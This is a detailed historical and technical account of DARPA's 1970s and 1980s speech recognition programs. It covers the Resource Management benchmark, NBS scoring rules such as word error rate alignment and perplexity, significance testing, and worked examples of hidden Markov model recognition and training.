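# DARPA's Strategic Computing speech program and the rise of benchmark testing in speech recognition

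## Why speech funding stopped and how DARPA restarted it, 1969–1986

In the mid-1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, at times called ARPA) began a large, coordinated research program on speech recognition, the conversion of spoken words into text by computer. The program was part of Strategic Computing, DARPA's effort from 1983 to 1993 to build machine intelligence for military uses, which cost about $1 billion. The program's systems are long obsolete, but the way DARPA ran it, which researchers now call the common task method, is still used. Every contractor worked on the same defined task, trained its system on the same recordings, and was scored by an agreed measure on test recordings that had been withheld. Contractors also had to explain their methods at regular meetings. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the federal measurement laboratory renamed the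 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, ran the tests.

DARPA had funded speech recognition once before, from 1971 to 1976. When the second program began, people still disagreed about whether the first had succeeded, largely because nobody had decided beforehand how to test the results.

Recognizing speech is hard for a computer in ways that human listeners rarely notice. Spoken English is made up of a few dozen sounds, or phones; the Strategic Computing researchers used a list of 48, plus silence. A recognizer has to identify the phones from the sound wave, and then the words they make. Word boundaries are clear if the speaker pauses after every word, but not in continuous speech, where neighboring phones run together and change each other's sound. Some words sound the same, so only context separates "turn right" from "turn write". Larger vocabularies contain more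 words that sound similar. People also pronounce the same word differently. Speaker-dependent systems get around this by training on the user's voice, but speaker-independent systems have to recognize voices they weren't trained on.

### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He wrote that the best systems were about 95% accurate for small vocabularies and few speakers. He saw no economically sound use for them and thought general-purpose recognition was still far off.

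*Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective by the speech engineer Furui (古井, 2015) that borrows Pierce's title, summarizes the letter's scientific argument about how people listen. Pierce argued that people hear very little of what others say to them and supply most of it from memory. On a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A general recognizer would therefore need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English, and no one knew how to build one.

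The rest of the letter attacked the field's conduct. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," Pierce wrote. He argued that researchers had spent much time and money without establishing anything basic or certain, and that what they called experiments were merely experiences. Pierce was respected enough for his criticism to do damage. Furui links the letter to the halt in Bell Laboratories' work on speech recognition, which resumed some years later under Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

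Pierce's point about listening applies most strongly to a machine that must handle anything anyone might say. A program built for one narrow task has an easier problem, because its designers can specify in advance which messages make sense and the program can guess among them, much as a listener does. DARPA bet on this advantage in its first speech program.

### The program of 1971–1976

Lawrence Roberts, who directed DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971. He did so against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the National Research Council's 1999 history of government support for computing. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended the program to continue for another five.

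Roberts had wanted much more than the program eventually promised. According to Bill Woods of the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), speaking in DARPA's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), the agency asked a group of experts for a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that would work in real time, in noise, for any number of speakers, within three years. The experts conferred for a couple of days and said no, but they thought there was a good chance of success given five years and easier conditions. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, written about 1977 by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Reddy, lists the targets they settled on: connected speech from many speakers, a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a restricted subject and grammar, and semantic errors below 10%. A semantic error is a sentence whose meaning the machine gets wrong, so mishearing "a" as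 "the" would usually not count.

Woods also described the experiments that gave the contractors some confidence. People trained to read spectrograms, charts of the energy in speech at each frequency over time, tried to name the phones in a sentence from the chart alone. They were wrong about 25% of the time, even though they could list several possibilities. In a second experiment, they could use a computer to search the vocabulary for words that fit their partial descriptions, and could also consider what would make a meaningful sentence. They then identified 96% of the words, and nearly all the remaining mistakes were confusions of "a" and "the". In experiments with spliced tape, listeners had trouble making out a word cut from the middle of a sentence until they heard a few of its neighbors. Pierce had said much the same about the noisy train, but Woods was more hopeful. He concluded that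 if the missing information lay in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, a program could be given those.

Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the targets. Bruce Lowerre and Reddy built it by compiling in advance a single network of all the sentences the grammar allowed, including each word's possible pronunciations. As speech came in, the program moved through this network from left to right, keeping only the best-matching path and those that scored nearly as well at each step, a shortcut called beam search. On a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words, Reddy reported a semantic error rate of 5% and a word error rate (substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by words spoken) of 3%. The system also ran about ten times faster than the targets required. It did much worse when it wasn't fitted to the speaker. On strings of spoken digits, a far easier task, its error rate was 2% with sound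 patterns fitted to the speaker and 7% with patterns meant for anyone.

Reddy considered this a rare case in artificial intelligence of a five-year prediction coming true on time and within budget. Wayne Lea of the Speech Communications Research Laboratory, who was reviewing the program for DARPA and the armed services, largely agreed. He wrote in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*, from about 1977, that HARPY, which Carnegie Mellon demonstrated on September 8, 1976, had substantially met the goals. Neither was disinterested, since Reddy led the Carnegie Mellon work and Lea had also been a contractor.

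The program had begun without a full plan for testing, as the National Research Council notes, and a quarrel followed over how the HARPY tests were handled. DARPA's own managers were divided, and some concluded that the program had missed its objectives.

Error rates for Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other late system, show how much the results depended on the grammar. With the simple grammar that HARPY used, Hearsay-II got the meaning wrong in 16% of sentences. A more complex grammar with the same 1,011 words made the test harder, and the same recognizer got the meaning wrong in 26% of sentences. The share of sentences containing any mistake rose from about 16% to about 42%. Reddy notes that these results came from about 100 utterances of the training data, so they are weak evidence of how Hearsay-II would have done on new speech. BBN and the System Development Corporation had aimed at a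 larger and more natural range of English than HARPY accepted, which in Lea's judgment left them too little time to test and refine their systems. Readers of the final reports could not tell whether HARPY was a better recognizer or had an easier test.

Lea called for future systems to face a common task, with the same speech data and the same subject, or else for measures for determining whether 50% on a hard task was better than 95% on an easy one. His laboratory had already studied the feasibility of a common task while the program was running. The central idea of the 1980s tests was therefore known about a decade earlier to people who had just watched a $15 million program end without an agreed result.

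### Why support ended

DARPA funded the first five years of the speech program to the end but declined to fund the second five that Roberts had planned. This is commonly explained as a withdrawal in 1976 because progress was too slow, but that is too simple, since money was already short before HARPY's demonstration. In November 1975, ten months before the demonstration, the DARPA manager Major Carlstrom opened the workshop by saying that the program would end in another year, that funds were very strained, and that the agency would probably find it hard to go on at the same level. According to DARPA's minutes, he also said that the agency believed strongly in recognition and wanted to keep the technology moving. The later dispute over HARPY may well have hardened the decision not to fund the second five years.

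Some government interest also survived. Speakers at the 1975 workshop included people from the Navy, the Air Force, the Army, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, several of whom had speech projects of their own. In July 1977 DARPA and the services jointly paid for Lea's review. But these efforts were modest, and no program as large as the first followed for years.

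Industry kept working on speech recognition, but on a different principle. During the DARPA program, James Baker, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student, had built a system called Dragon, first shown in April 1974. According to Reddy, it was the first connected-speech system to use a Markov model, a statistical description of speech as a chain of states with a probability attached to each step. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Carnegie Mellon's earlier Hearsay-I, but was five to ten times slower because it searched every possible path. HARPY adopted Dragon's single network but dropped its transition probabilities.

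James Baker and Janet Baker received their doctorates in 1975 and moved to IBM, one of very few places attempting continuous speech recognition with a large vocabulary. The National Research Council describes a program they developed there that handled 1,000 words and needed about an hour of computer time per sentence. They left IBM in 1979 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. IBM's own group continued its work, so by the time DARPA returned to speech research, industry had been developing the statistical approach for several years without the agency's help.

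### What Strategic Computing bought

DARPA's renewed interest began with the opposite approach, the close study of speech sounds. By 1977 Lea had found that work on grammar and meaning had progressed enough that acoustics was again the main limit. In 1978 and 1979 researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT concluded that the sound signal was far easier to analyze than people had believed. If so, a program that measured the right features of the sound might recognize phones, the individual speech sounds, well enough to rely less on guesswork. Faster computers were on the way, and Strategic Computing, which DARPA planned in 1983, included military applications that seemed to need speech recognition.

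DARPA divided the work into two efforts, each with a contractor responsible for combining the others' results into a working system. Texas Instruments was the integrator for "robust" speech, meaning recognition in noise and from speakers under stress. Five contractors with eight projects contributed to this effort, which was intended for the Pilot's Associate, a planned computer assistant for fighter pilots. Carnegie Mellon was the integrator for continuous speech, an effort with eight contractors and nine projects that supported a battle-management system for the Navy. The goal was to let an admiral ask the computer questions such as how far a battle group could sail at twenty knots on its present fuel.

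The overall goal was to recognize continuous, natural speech from any speaker, with a 10,000-word vocabulary, moderate background noise and low stress. Roberts had asked for the same vocabulary size in 1971, but his experts had cut it to 1,000 words. HARPY had handled 1,000 words, using sound patterns fitted to the speaker and a grammar that specified every permissible sentence.

Sources disagree about when funding resumed. The linguist Mark Liberman, who has written on the history of the common task method, holds that there was no significant US funding until 1986, while the National Research Council dates the return of large-scale funding to 1984. *Speech Recognition* (ed. Baumann, 1986), the earliest relevant proceedings of the new program, covers work from September 1985 to February 1986. By the end of that period, the contractors had 17 technical reports to present, Carnegie Mellon had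 a phonetic recognizer that DARPA's manager had already seen demonstrated, and a large shared collection of recordings was in progress. Research on that scale must have had funding by 1985 at the latest, so Liberman's date is too late. The evidence for 1984 is weaker. The volume carries a 1984 contract number, but that contract belongs to the company that organized the workshop and doesn't show when the research contracts began, and the National Research Council relied mainly on published accounts and interviews. The gap in large-scale DARPA support therefore lasted eight or nine years.

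### The workshop of February 1986

More than 45 people met in Palo Alto, California, on February 19 and 20, 1986. The research groups came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory, BBN, Texas Instruments, SRI International, Schlumberger, NBS, an Air Force medical laboratory and Dragon Systems, a recent addition. The Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency also sent people.

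Much of the work they presented was knowledge-based, in which experts designed the features and rules by studying speech. Carnegie Mellon's phonetic classifier, for example, had four modules, each responsible for a family of sounds such as stops (like "t" and "k") or fricatives (like "s" and "f"). To build a module, the researchers printed a picture of every place the program had marked as a sound of that family. They sorted the pictures into piles by eye, decided which features distinguished the piles, and wrote procedures to measure those features. When the classifier failed on new speech, they went back to the pictures. The group valued the method because a person could understand and correct each error, but every distinction required a great deal of expert labor. Lincoln Laboratory, by contrast, presented work on noise and stress that used hidden Markov models, in which the computer learns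 the probabilities from recordings. The program therefore included both approaches from the start, and its plan did not choose between them.

Commander Allen Sears, DARPA's program manager for speech, told the meeting that cooperation was the essence of the program. He wanted groups to build whatever had worked into their own systems, regardless of who had invented it, and to avoid duplicating one another's research. He also asked them to remember that the final goal was a relevant demonstration.

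Four outside experts gave their reactions on the second day, including Lowerre, who had built HARPY and was by then at Hewlett-Packard, and Fred Jelinek of IBM. They were generally complimentary and thought the schedule tight but realistic. They wanted enough good test data to make sure the final systems would be robust, and one warned that a speaker can always make a system fail, sometimes without trying. According to Baumann, Jelinek cautioned that the "not-invented-here syndrome is hard to break" and that teams would have to accept the selected techniques and move on, whichever group had produced them. Sears could order contractors to share their work, but he could not easily convince a laboratory that a rival's method was better than its own, and he did not yet have common results to use as evidence.

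Before the meeting closed, Sears announced that David Pallett of NBS would manage performance evaluation and the collection of shared recordings, and that James Hieronymus, also of NBS, would manage technical integration. NBS was already doing similar work, and Pallett had presented a benchmark at the same workshop for speaker-dependent recognition of a small set of words and the letters of the alphabet. His appointment extended this work to the whole program and gave the scoring to an agency whose business was measurement. NBS also had some stake in the research, since its staff were presenting work on speech sounds.

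### Sears or Wayne?

Histories of the common task method usually credit another DARPA manager, Charles Wayne. In Liberman's version, Wayne arrived in 1985 and designed the method to protect against the "glamour and deceit" that Pierce had complained of in 1969. The story is attractive because it connects Pierce's letter, which had discredited the field, to the method that restored it.

The program's own papers do not support the date. Sears was the manager in February 1986, when Pallett took charge of evaluation. He was still the manager in March 1987, according to DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop in San Diego. By then performance evaluation was one of the two main agenda items, the contractors had been through a "dress rehearsal" that month, and Pallett had written procedures for the benchmark tests. Wayne, who came to DARPA to run the speech program in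 1988, does not appear in the foreword to either volume.

Wayne may have had some influence from outside before then, and two forewords cannot rule it out. The motive Liberman describes may also be a fair account of how Wayne later saw the method. But the National Research Council gives a more immediate explanation of how the tests began: after the quarrel over the tests of the 1970s, DARPA's managers and the researchers they funded agreed in advance on how to evaluate the new systems. On the evidence of the time, Sears and Pallett deserve the credit for starting the tests, using an idea Lea had already published, and Wayne inherited the tests when they were already running.

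## The Resource Management task and how systems were scored, 1985–1989

DARPA's contractors needed a shared task to compare scores, and they took one from the Navy side of Strategic Computing. In Resource Management (RM), a person reads aloud a question or command about naval ships, and the recognizer has to transcribe the words but not answer the question. The targets of the 1970s had concerned only the meaning of a sentence, but RM systems were scored on every word.

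### Writing and recording the sentences

Researchers at BBN wrote the sentences by collecting about 950 patterns that covered the task and filling each with different words to make about three sentences, for a total of 2,835. They picked 600 of these by hand for training speaker-dependent systems, and all the test sentences came from the rest.

The vocabulary had about 1,000 words. Price, Fisher and colleagues, who described it in *The DARPA 1000-word resource management database for continuous speech recognition* (1988), intended it to be logically complete and "habitable", meaning roughly that a user could stay within it without strain. Pallett acknowledged that the standard list of 991 words used for scoring was not logically complete. It covered every word in the recordings, which was enough for testing but might not have been enough for naval use.

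Texas Instruments made the recordings between October 1986 and March 26, 1987, the last day of the San Diego workshop. The company's William Fisher described the work in the workshop proceedings compiled by Baumann. Speakers sat in a sound-isolated booth, wore a headset microphone and read each sentence from a screen in a "natural" voice. The booth stood on a steel subfloor with air springs, which cut low-frequency noise by 20 to 25 decibels. The speaker and the recording director both listened to every recording to catch mistakes. The corpus therefore contained read speech recorded in quiet, although the program's overall goal was natural speech in moderate background noise.

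Fisher's team chose the speakers, with SRI's help, from 630 people who had already recorded sentences for another DARPA corpus, TIMIT. They divided the RM sentences as follows:

| | Speaker-independent part | Speaker-dependent part |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 80 speakers, 40 sentences each | 12 speakers, 600 sentences each |
| Development test | 40 other speakers, 30 sentences each | The same 12 speakers, 100 sentences each |
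| Evaluation test | 40 other speakers, 30 sentences each | The same 12 speakers, 100 sentences each |

Speakers also read a few sentences meant to reveal their dialect and spelled some words aloud. In total, the 160 speakers in the first part made 57 recordings each, and the 12 in the second part made 1,012 each. That makes 21,264 recordings, consistent with the more than 21,000 that Price and colleagues report. The 12 speaker-dependent subjects made more than half of them.

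### The tests of 1987–1989

Planning for a formal test began before Pallett took charge of evaluation in February 1986. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett 1987) traces it to a Strategic Computing draft of December 6, 1985, on the "performance evaluation of generic artificial intelligence technology". The title suggests that DARPA meant to evaluate more than speech recognition. Several contractors received annotated parts of the draft in June 1986, and Pallett discussed them that summer with researchers from five of the laboratories. He modeled the resulting procedure on his 1985 paper about assessing speech recognizers, published in NBS's research journal.

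Only BBN and Carnegie Mellon took part in the trial of March 1987, and they took different tests. BBN ran its speaker-dependent system on 25 sentences from each of four speakers. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported on its speaker-independent system, ANGEL, using ten sentences from each of ten other speakers. The planners had intended to use 1,200 sentences for each kind of system, but in January they cut the number to 100, partly because processing took so long. Each laboratory chose its own grammar and scored its own output with its own software. NIST's outline of the trial, *Resource Management Test*, also places no restrictions on the material for training speaker-independent systems. The results therefore could not show which laboratory had the better recognizer.

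Three "live talkers" also visited both laboratories. In a computer lab or conference room, each read ten sentences that a system could use to adapt to the new voice, then 30 test sentences. Two of them were supposed to wait for the machine to recognize each sentence before reading the next. In half an hour they typically got through three to five sentences, and they read the rest for processing later. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, reports faster responses in the 1987 live tests, typically within 30 seconds, presumably referring to the second round, in October.

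The visits provided a check on the recordings. Error rates for the visitors were comparable to those for the speakers recorded in Texas, but higher than those for some highly experienced speakers whom laboratories used in demonstrations. A demonstration could therefore make a system look more accurate than it would be for a newcomer. NBS dropped the live tests in 1988 after finding that they took considerable effort.

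In October 1987 BBN and Carnegie Mellon had test sentences in common for the first time. BBN's set had 200 sentences and Carnegie Mellon's had 160, with 100 appearing in both. NBS also supplied standard scoring software, in which its programmers had combined the best features of packages from BBN, Carnegie Mellon, Texas Instruments and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Lincoln ran the same tests on its own system the following spring.

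The test of June 1988 was much closer to a common task. NBS chose 25 sentences from each of the 12 speaker-dependent subjects and gave the same 300 to both kinds of system. Speaker-dependent systems could train on 600 sentences from each of those speakers. Researchers at a workshop that May agreed on a standard training set for speaker-independent systems, made up of 2,880 sentences from 72 speakers. Eight of the 12 test speakers had also recorded sentences for the speaker-independent part of the corpus, and the researchers left those eight out of the training set because a system that had trained on their voices would have had an unfair advantage.

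Until February 1989, NBS held back the evaluation set and took its test sentences from the development set, choosing mostly recordings it had not used before. For the next test, according to *October 1989 Benchmark Tests*, NIST released another 300 evaluation sentences for each kind of system, with ten new speakers in the speaker-independent set. It also encouraged participants to rerun some of the February sentences, which could help show whether a system did better on material its designers had already seen. In *Benchmark tests for DARPA resource management database performance evaluations*, Pallett (1989) expected the recordings to be available soon to a wider community outside the program.

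### Counting the errors

Laboratories first had to agree on what counted as a word. In March 1987 BBN's system treated San Diego as two words, and Carnegie Mellon's sometimes printed "CITRUS-1", apparently for one of several pronunciations of "citrus". NBS adopted a standard spelling in which SAN-DIEGO is one word, BERING SEA is two, and the year 1987 is three.

The scoring program then aligns the recognizer's output with the reference, the words the speaker was supposed to read. Each error is a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), a deletion (a missing word), or an insertion (an extra word). Many alignments are possible, so the program gives each error a penalty and finds the alignment with the lowest total. NBS set equal penalties for deletions and insertions, and made the two together larger than the penalty for a substitution. Penalties of 3 for a deletion or insertion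 and 4 for a substitution meet these conditions.

Checking every alignment separately would take far too long, so the program uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer from shorter pieces. Let C(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i words of the reference with the first j words of the output. The program fills in a table of these costs by taking the smallest of three numbers at each step:

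- C(i−1, j−1), plus 4 if the two latest words differ
- C(i−1, j) + 3, which treats the latest reference word as deleted
- C(i, j−1) + 3, which treats the latest output word as inserted

The last cell holds the cost of the best alignment, and tracing back through the choices recovers the errors. Suppose the speaker reads HOW MANY SHIPS ARE IN THE BERING SEA and the recognizer prints HOW MANY SHIP ARE IN BERING SEA NOW. The program finds this alignment:

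| Reference | HOW | MANY | SHIPS | ARE | IN | THE | BERING | SEA | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | HOW | MANY | SHIP | ARE | IN | – | BERING | SEA | NOW |
| Result | correct | correct | substitution | correct | correct | deletion | correct | correct | insertion |

The total penalty is 10. Comparing the two strings position by position would give four substitutions, including THE paired with BERING, BERING with SEA and SEA with NOW, for a penalty of 16, even though the recognizer got "Bering Sea" right.

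With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N words in the reference, the word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N = (1 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 37.5%.

The share of words correct is (N − S − D) / N, or 75%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because the share correct ignores insertions. A recognizer could therefore score well on it and still add so many extra words that the transcript was useless.

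In the papers it presented in March 1987, BBN added insertions to the denominator, giving (S + D + I) / (N + I), or 33.3% in this example. The choice of formula matters mainly when results are poor. Pallett gives representative figures for the best results of October 1987 as 2.5% substitutions, 2.5% insertions and 1.5% deletions, which make a WER of 6.5%, or 6.3% by BBN's formula. For the worst results, obtained without a grammar, he gives 78% substitutions, 75% insertions and 1.5% deletions. The WER is then about 155%, since extra words can push it past 100%, while BBN's formula gives 88%. By June 1988 NBS required every laboratory to base its percentages on the number of words in the reference.

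NBS counted errors even when they didn't change the meaning, such as "MAX" for "MAXIMUM". It also counted missing instances of "the", which made up a large share of the errors in good systems, though most didn't affect the meaning. A sentence was scored as correct only if every word was correct. Laboratories could report how many sentences were wrong only because of a missing "the", but only as a supplement to the main score.

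In June 1988, NBS began accepting either of two homophones, such as "right" and "write", when a system ran without a grammar and had only the sound to go on. Choosing the wrong one remained an error when the system used a grammar, which should help to distinguish them. According to NIST's summary, *June 1988 Benchmark Tests*, the change followed a precedent set by Kai-Fu Lee, who had built Carnegie Mellon's SPHINX recognizer for his dissertation. Pallett expected it to improve the no-grammar scores slightly, so part of any gain in those scores between October 1987 and June 1988 came from the new scoring rule.

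### Grammar and perplexity

Differences in grammar had made the results of the 1970s hard to compare. For the Resource Management tests, NBS had each system run twice on the same sentences, once with a grammar and once without, changing nothing else. Without a grammar, any word in the vocabulary could follow any other. The laboratories chose their own grammars in 1987, but in June 1988 NBS adopted a standard word-pair grammar developed at BBN, which Lee had also used for SPHINX. It lists which words may follow each word, without assigning probabilities.

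Perplexity measures how much choice a grammar leaves. If a grammar gives a test text of n words the probability P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), then

perplexity = P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)^(−1/n).

It is natural to assume that all the next words a word-pair grammar permits are equally likely. Perplexity is then the geometric mean of the number of words permitted at each point. If a three-word text offers 10, 60 and 360 choices in turn, its probability is 1/216,000 and its perplexity is 60, the cube root of 216,000. The standard word-pair grammar also has a perplexity of about 60 on RM sentences. Without a grammar, perplexity equals the vocabulary size, nominally 1,000, so the grammar cut the effective number of choices by a factor of more than 16.

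The perplexity figure is only a rough guide to difficulty. In a March 1987 paper, BBN described a single grammar, for a smaller task of 350 words, as having a "maximum perplexity" of 30 and an estimated perplexity of 20 on a test set. In June 1988 the laboratories still had no agreed procedure for describing their grammars, and Pallett wrote that the matter needed active attention. Perplexity also ignores how similar the words sound, although sixty words that rhyme are harder to tell apart than sixty that sound nothing alike. Making everyone use the same grammar avoided both problems, at least for comparisons within RM.

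### Weaknesses the organizers recorded

Pallett openly acknowledged defects in his own tests. The most serious concerned the grammars. BBN and Carnegie Mellon both had the full list of RM sentences before the March 1987 trial, and Pallett noted that some of the grammars had been fitted to it, including the test sentences. The recognizers were therefore tested on new recordings of sentences their designers already had. A grammar made this way never rules out the right answer, whereas real users say things that nobody has anticipated. BBN also derived the standard word-pair grammar from RM material, so later scores with a grammar probably kept some of this advantage, though scores without one were unaffected.

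Under the rules, laboratories were also not supposed to tune their systems by running the same test repeatedly, but they could reuse the test recordings to show the effect of a different grammar, training strategy or type of model. Pallett recognized that so many exceptions amounted to training on the test material and limited its future value.

For the speaker-dependent tests, NBS typically used the first 25 sentences on a speaker's tape, and further blocks in later rounds, rather than choosing sentences at random. People tended to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually toward the end. If this made the later blocks harder, comparisons between the early and later tests would understate the systems' progress.

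In October 1987 NBS reused 40 sentences that BBN's system had got wrong under at least one condition in March. It wanted to show progress on difficult material, but nobody completed the analysis. The results would have been hard to interpret anyway, because almost any change to a system is likely to fix some of its past errors, and a test made up only of those errors doesn't reveal new ones elsewhere. Including these sentences also tended to lower the overall results, and Pallett recommended reporting them separately.

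Melvyn Hunt of the National Research Council of Canada found that the alignment could count two errors as one. Suppose the recognizer in the earlier example had printed IN NOW BERING SEA. It might have misheard "the" as "now", or missed "the" and inserted "now". The program always counts one substitution, because it penalizes a substitution less than a deletion plus an insertion. Such accidental pairings occur more often when a transcript contains more errors.

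Hunt simulated this for eight-word sentences and a 1,000-word vocabulary, the conditions closest to RM, and Pallett published the results. At the accuracy of the best October systems, the bias was negligible, with alignment measuring 1.58% deletions against a true rate of 1.66%. In a simulation of very poor recognition, it measured 0.16% deletions against a true 26.9%, and 73.2% insertions against a true 100%. These figures give a total error rate of about 154% measured and 181% true. The share of words correct was nearly the same, at 19.4% measured and 19.0% true, and Hunt suggested that it was the more reliable measure.

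In *Evaluating the performance of connected-word speech recognition systems* (1988), Hunt proposed using the start and end times of words, so that a word in the output would count only if it came at the right moment. NBS decided that marking all those times by hand would take more work than the extra precision justified, particularly for good systems. This was reasonable for runs with a grammar, where the best systems were already accurate, but for the worst runs without one, the separate counts of insertions and deletions meant very little.

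### Differences due to chance

The test sets were also small. The 100 sentences for each kind of system in March 1987 contained a little over 800 words. If a system gets 5% of 800 words wrong, and the errors are independent, the standard error of its measured error rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 800), or about 0.77 percentage points. The 95% interval is roughly ±1.5 points, so the system's long-run error rate could plausibly be from 3.5% to 6.5%. The 300 sentences of June 1988, with about 2,500 words, narrow the interval to about ±0.9 points.

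Errors in continuous speech are not independent, though. One misrecognized word can cause an error in the next, and some voices are much harder to recognize than others. The real uncertainty was therefore larger, especially with only four speakers. Pallett's instructions for June 1988 required percentages for each speaker and condition, but did not require a test of whether a difference between two systems could be due to chance.

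Gillick and Cox (1989) presented two such tests for systems run on the same data in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*. One, McNemar's test, ignores the words that both systems got right or both got wrong. It counts the words that only the first system got wrong (b) and those that only the second got wrong (c), then checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would allow, using z = (b − c) / √(b + c). Suppose the first system makes 40 errors in 800 words and the second makes 30, with 20 errors in common. Then b is 20, c is 10 and z is about 1.8, just below the conventional threshold of 1.96, so the drop in the error rate from 5% to 3.75% would not be enough to establish that the second system was better.

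McNemar's test assumes independent errors, so Gillick and Cox recommended it mainly for words spoken in isolation. For connected speech they proposed a matched-pairs test, which compares the number of errors two systems make on each stretch of speech, such as a sentence, and so allows errors within a stretch to depend on one another. The test divides the average difference by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of stretches. Suppose one system makes 0.1 fewer errors per sentence than another, which is about 1.2 points of WER on RM sentences, and s is 0.6. The result is 1.7 with 100 sentences, which could easily be chance, and 2.9 with 300, which probably is not. But the test treats sentences from the same speaker as independent, and the 300 sentences of June 1988 came from only 12 people.

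## How hidden Markov models came to dominate the tests

Two laboratories took part in the 1987 tests: Carnegie Mellon with ANGEL, a recognizer that relied on rules designed by experts, and BBN with BYBLOS, which used hidden Markov models (HMMs). By April 1988 Carnegie Mellon was reporting results for a new recognizer, SPHINX, which also used HMMs.

### Rules drawn from pictures of speech

Carnegie Mellon's researchers reasoned that the evidence for a speech sound lies in several places. To tell a "t" from a "k" between two vowels, a listener may use the end of the first vowel, the silence, the burst of noise after it and the start of the second vowel. In Baumann's 1986 proceedings, the group described how it measured such features and plotted labeled examples on a screen. A researcher then drew boundaries around the clusters by hand, nesting some inside others, until the boundaries formed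 a decision tree. MIT took a similar approach, using models of the ear to analyze speech and dividing it into segments to classify.

The next stage turned phones into words. In Baumann's 1987 proceedings, Alexander Rudnicky and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon described a program that matched the phones against a network of pronunciations built with more than 150 rules. On an electronic-mail task with 324 words, it ranked the right word first only 32% of the time and in the top ten 76% of the time. When people who could read spectrograms supplied the phones instead, the figures rose to 60% and 93%. A better phone classifier would therefore have helped a great deal, but even with expert labels the first choice was wrong for four words in ten. The measure was strict because "end" competed with "send" and no grammar had yet narrowed the choice.

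Carnegie Mellon's system had already used statistics in its grammar. In the same volume, Richard Stern and colleagues compared ways of choosing the sentence from expert phone labels. Their program found 58% of the words with no grammar and 83% with a network compiled from about 350 handwritten rules. It found 87% with a trigram model, which estimates from sample sentences how likely each category of word is after the previous two. However, the sample sentences apparently included the test sentences, which would have helped the trigram model.

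### How an HMM recognizes speech

BYBLOS first reduced speech to a string of labels. Every 10 milliseconds it computed 14 numbers describing the sound's spectrum and replaced them with the label of the nearest of 256 stored templates. An HMM gives the probability that a given phone or word would produce a given string of labels. It consists of states, each with one set of probabilities for which state comes next and another for which label the state produces. The states are "hidden" because a recording yields only the labels, which several sequences of states could have produced.

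A miniature model with two states, A and B, and two labels, x and y, is enough to show the method:

| State | Repeats | Moves to B | Produces x | Produces y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | – | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose the recording gives x, x, y, and the model must start in A and end in B. Only two paths are possible:

- AAB: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.108
- ABB: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.067

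AAB is the better explanation. But two seconds of speech produce 200 labels, and a recognizer has thousands of states, so it cannot list every path. Viterbi search keeps only the best path into each state at each step. After x, x, the best path into A scores 0.384 and the best into B scores 0.096. To reach B at the third label, the program compares 0.384 × 0.4 = 0.154 with 0.096 × 1 = 0.096, keeps the larger, and multiplies it by 0.7 for the y. The result is 0.108, as before. With N states and T labels, this takes at most about N² × T steps, while the number of paths can approach N to the power T.

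To recognize a sentence, the program joins phone models into words and words into one large network, then searches the whole network in this way. It looks for the word sequence W that maximizes

P(labels | W) × P(W).

The HMMs supply the first factor and the grammar supplies the second.

Strictly, the probability of a word sequence is the sum over all its paths (0.175 in the example), not the score of the best path. BBN therefore modified the search to add up the scores of the paths entering each state. *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), BBN's final report on its contract, found that this lowered the error rate by about two percentage points, whether the rate started at 30% or 5%.

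Training uses the same paths to improve the probabilities. AAB accounts for 0.108 / 0.175, or 62%, of the total, and ABB for the other 38%. The training program credits each path with its share. A repeats once in AAB and never in ABB, so the expected number of repeats is 0.62. A moves to B exactly once on either path. The new probability that A repeats is therefore

0.62 / (0.62 + 1) = 0.38,

down from 0.6. The labels work the same way. A produces only x on both paths, so its probability of producing x rises from 0.8 to 1. B is expected to produce x 0.38 times and y once, so its probability of producing x falls from 0.3 to 0.28. With all the new values in place, the probability of the sequence x, x, y rises from 0.175 to about 0.295. The program repeats the procedure over all the training speech. No round can make the training speech less probable, although the process may settle on values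 that are not the best possible.

The program needs only the recordings, the words of each sentence and a pronouncing dictionary, so nobody has to mark where each phone begins and ends. But the example also shows the problem with too little data. After one round, A can never produce y, because y did not turn up there in three labels of training. A single y in the wrong place would then rule out the right word. To prevent this, BBN smoothed the probabilities so that rare labels kept some chance of occurring.

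### Allowing for neighboring sounds

The "t" in "stop" sounds different from the "t" in "top", and a single model for "t" blurs the two. BBN therefore trained separate models for each phone depending on the phones on either side. A phone together with its two neighbors is called a triphone. BBN's 61 phone symbols allow 61³, or 226,981, triphones, but most never occur, and many that do are too rare to train reliable models. BBN therefore blended each triphone model with simpler models that ignored one or both neighbors, giving the triphone model more weight when it had more training data.

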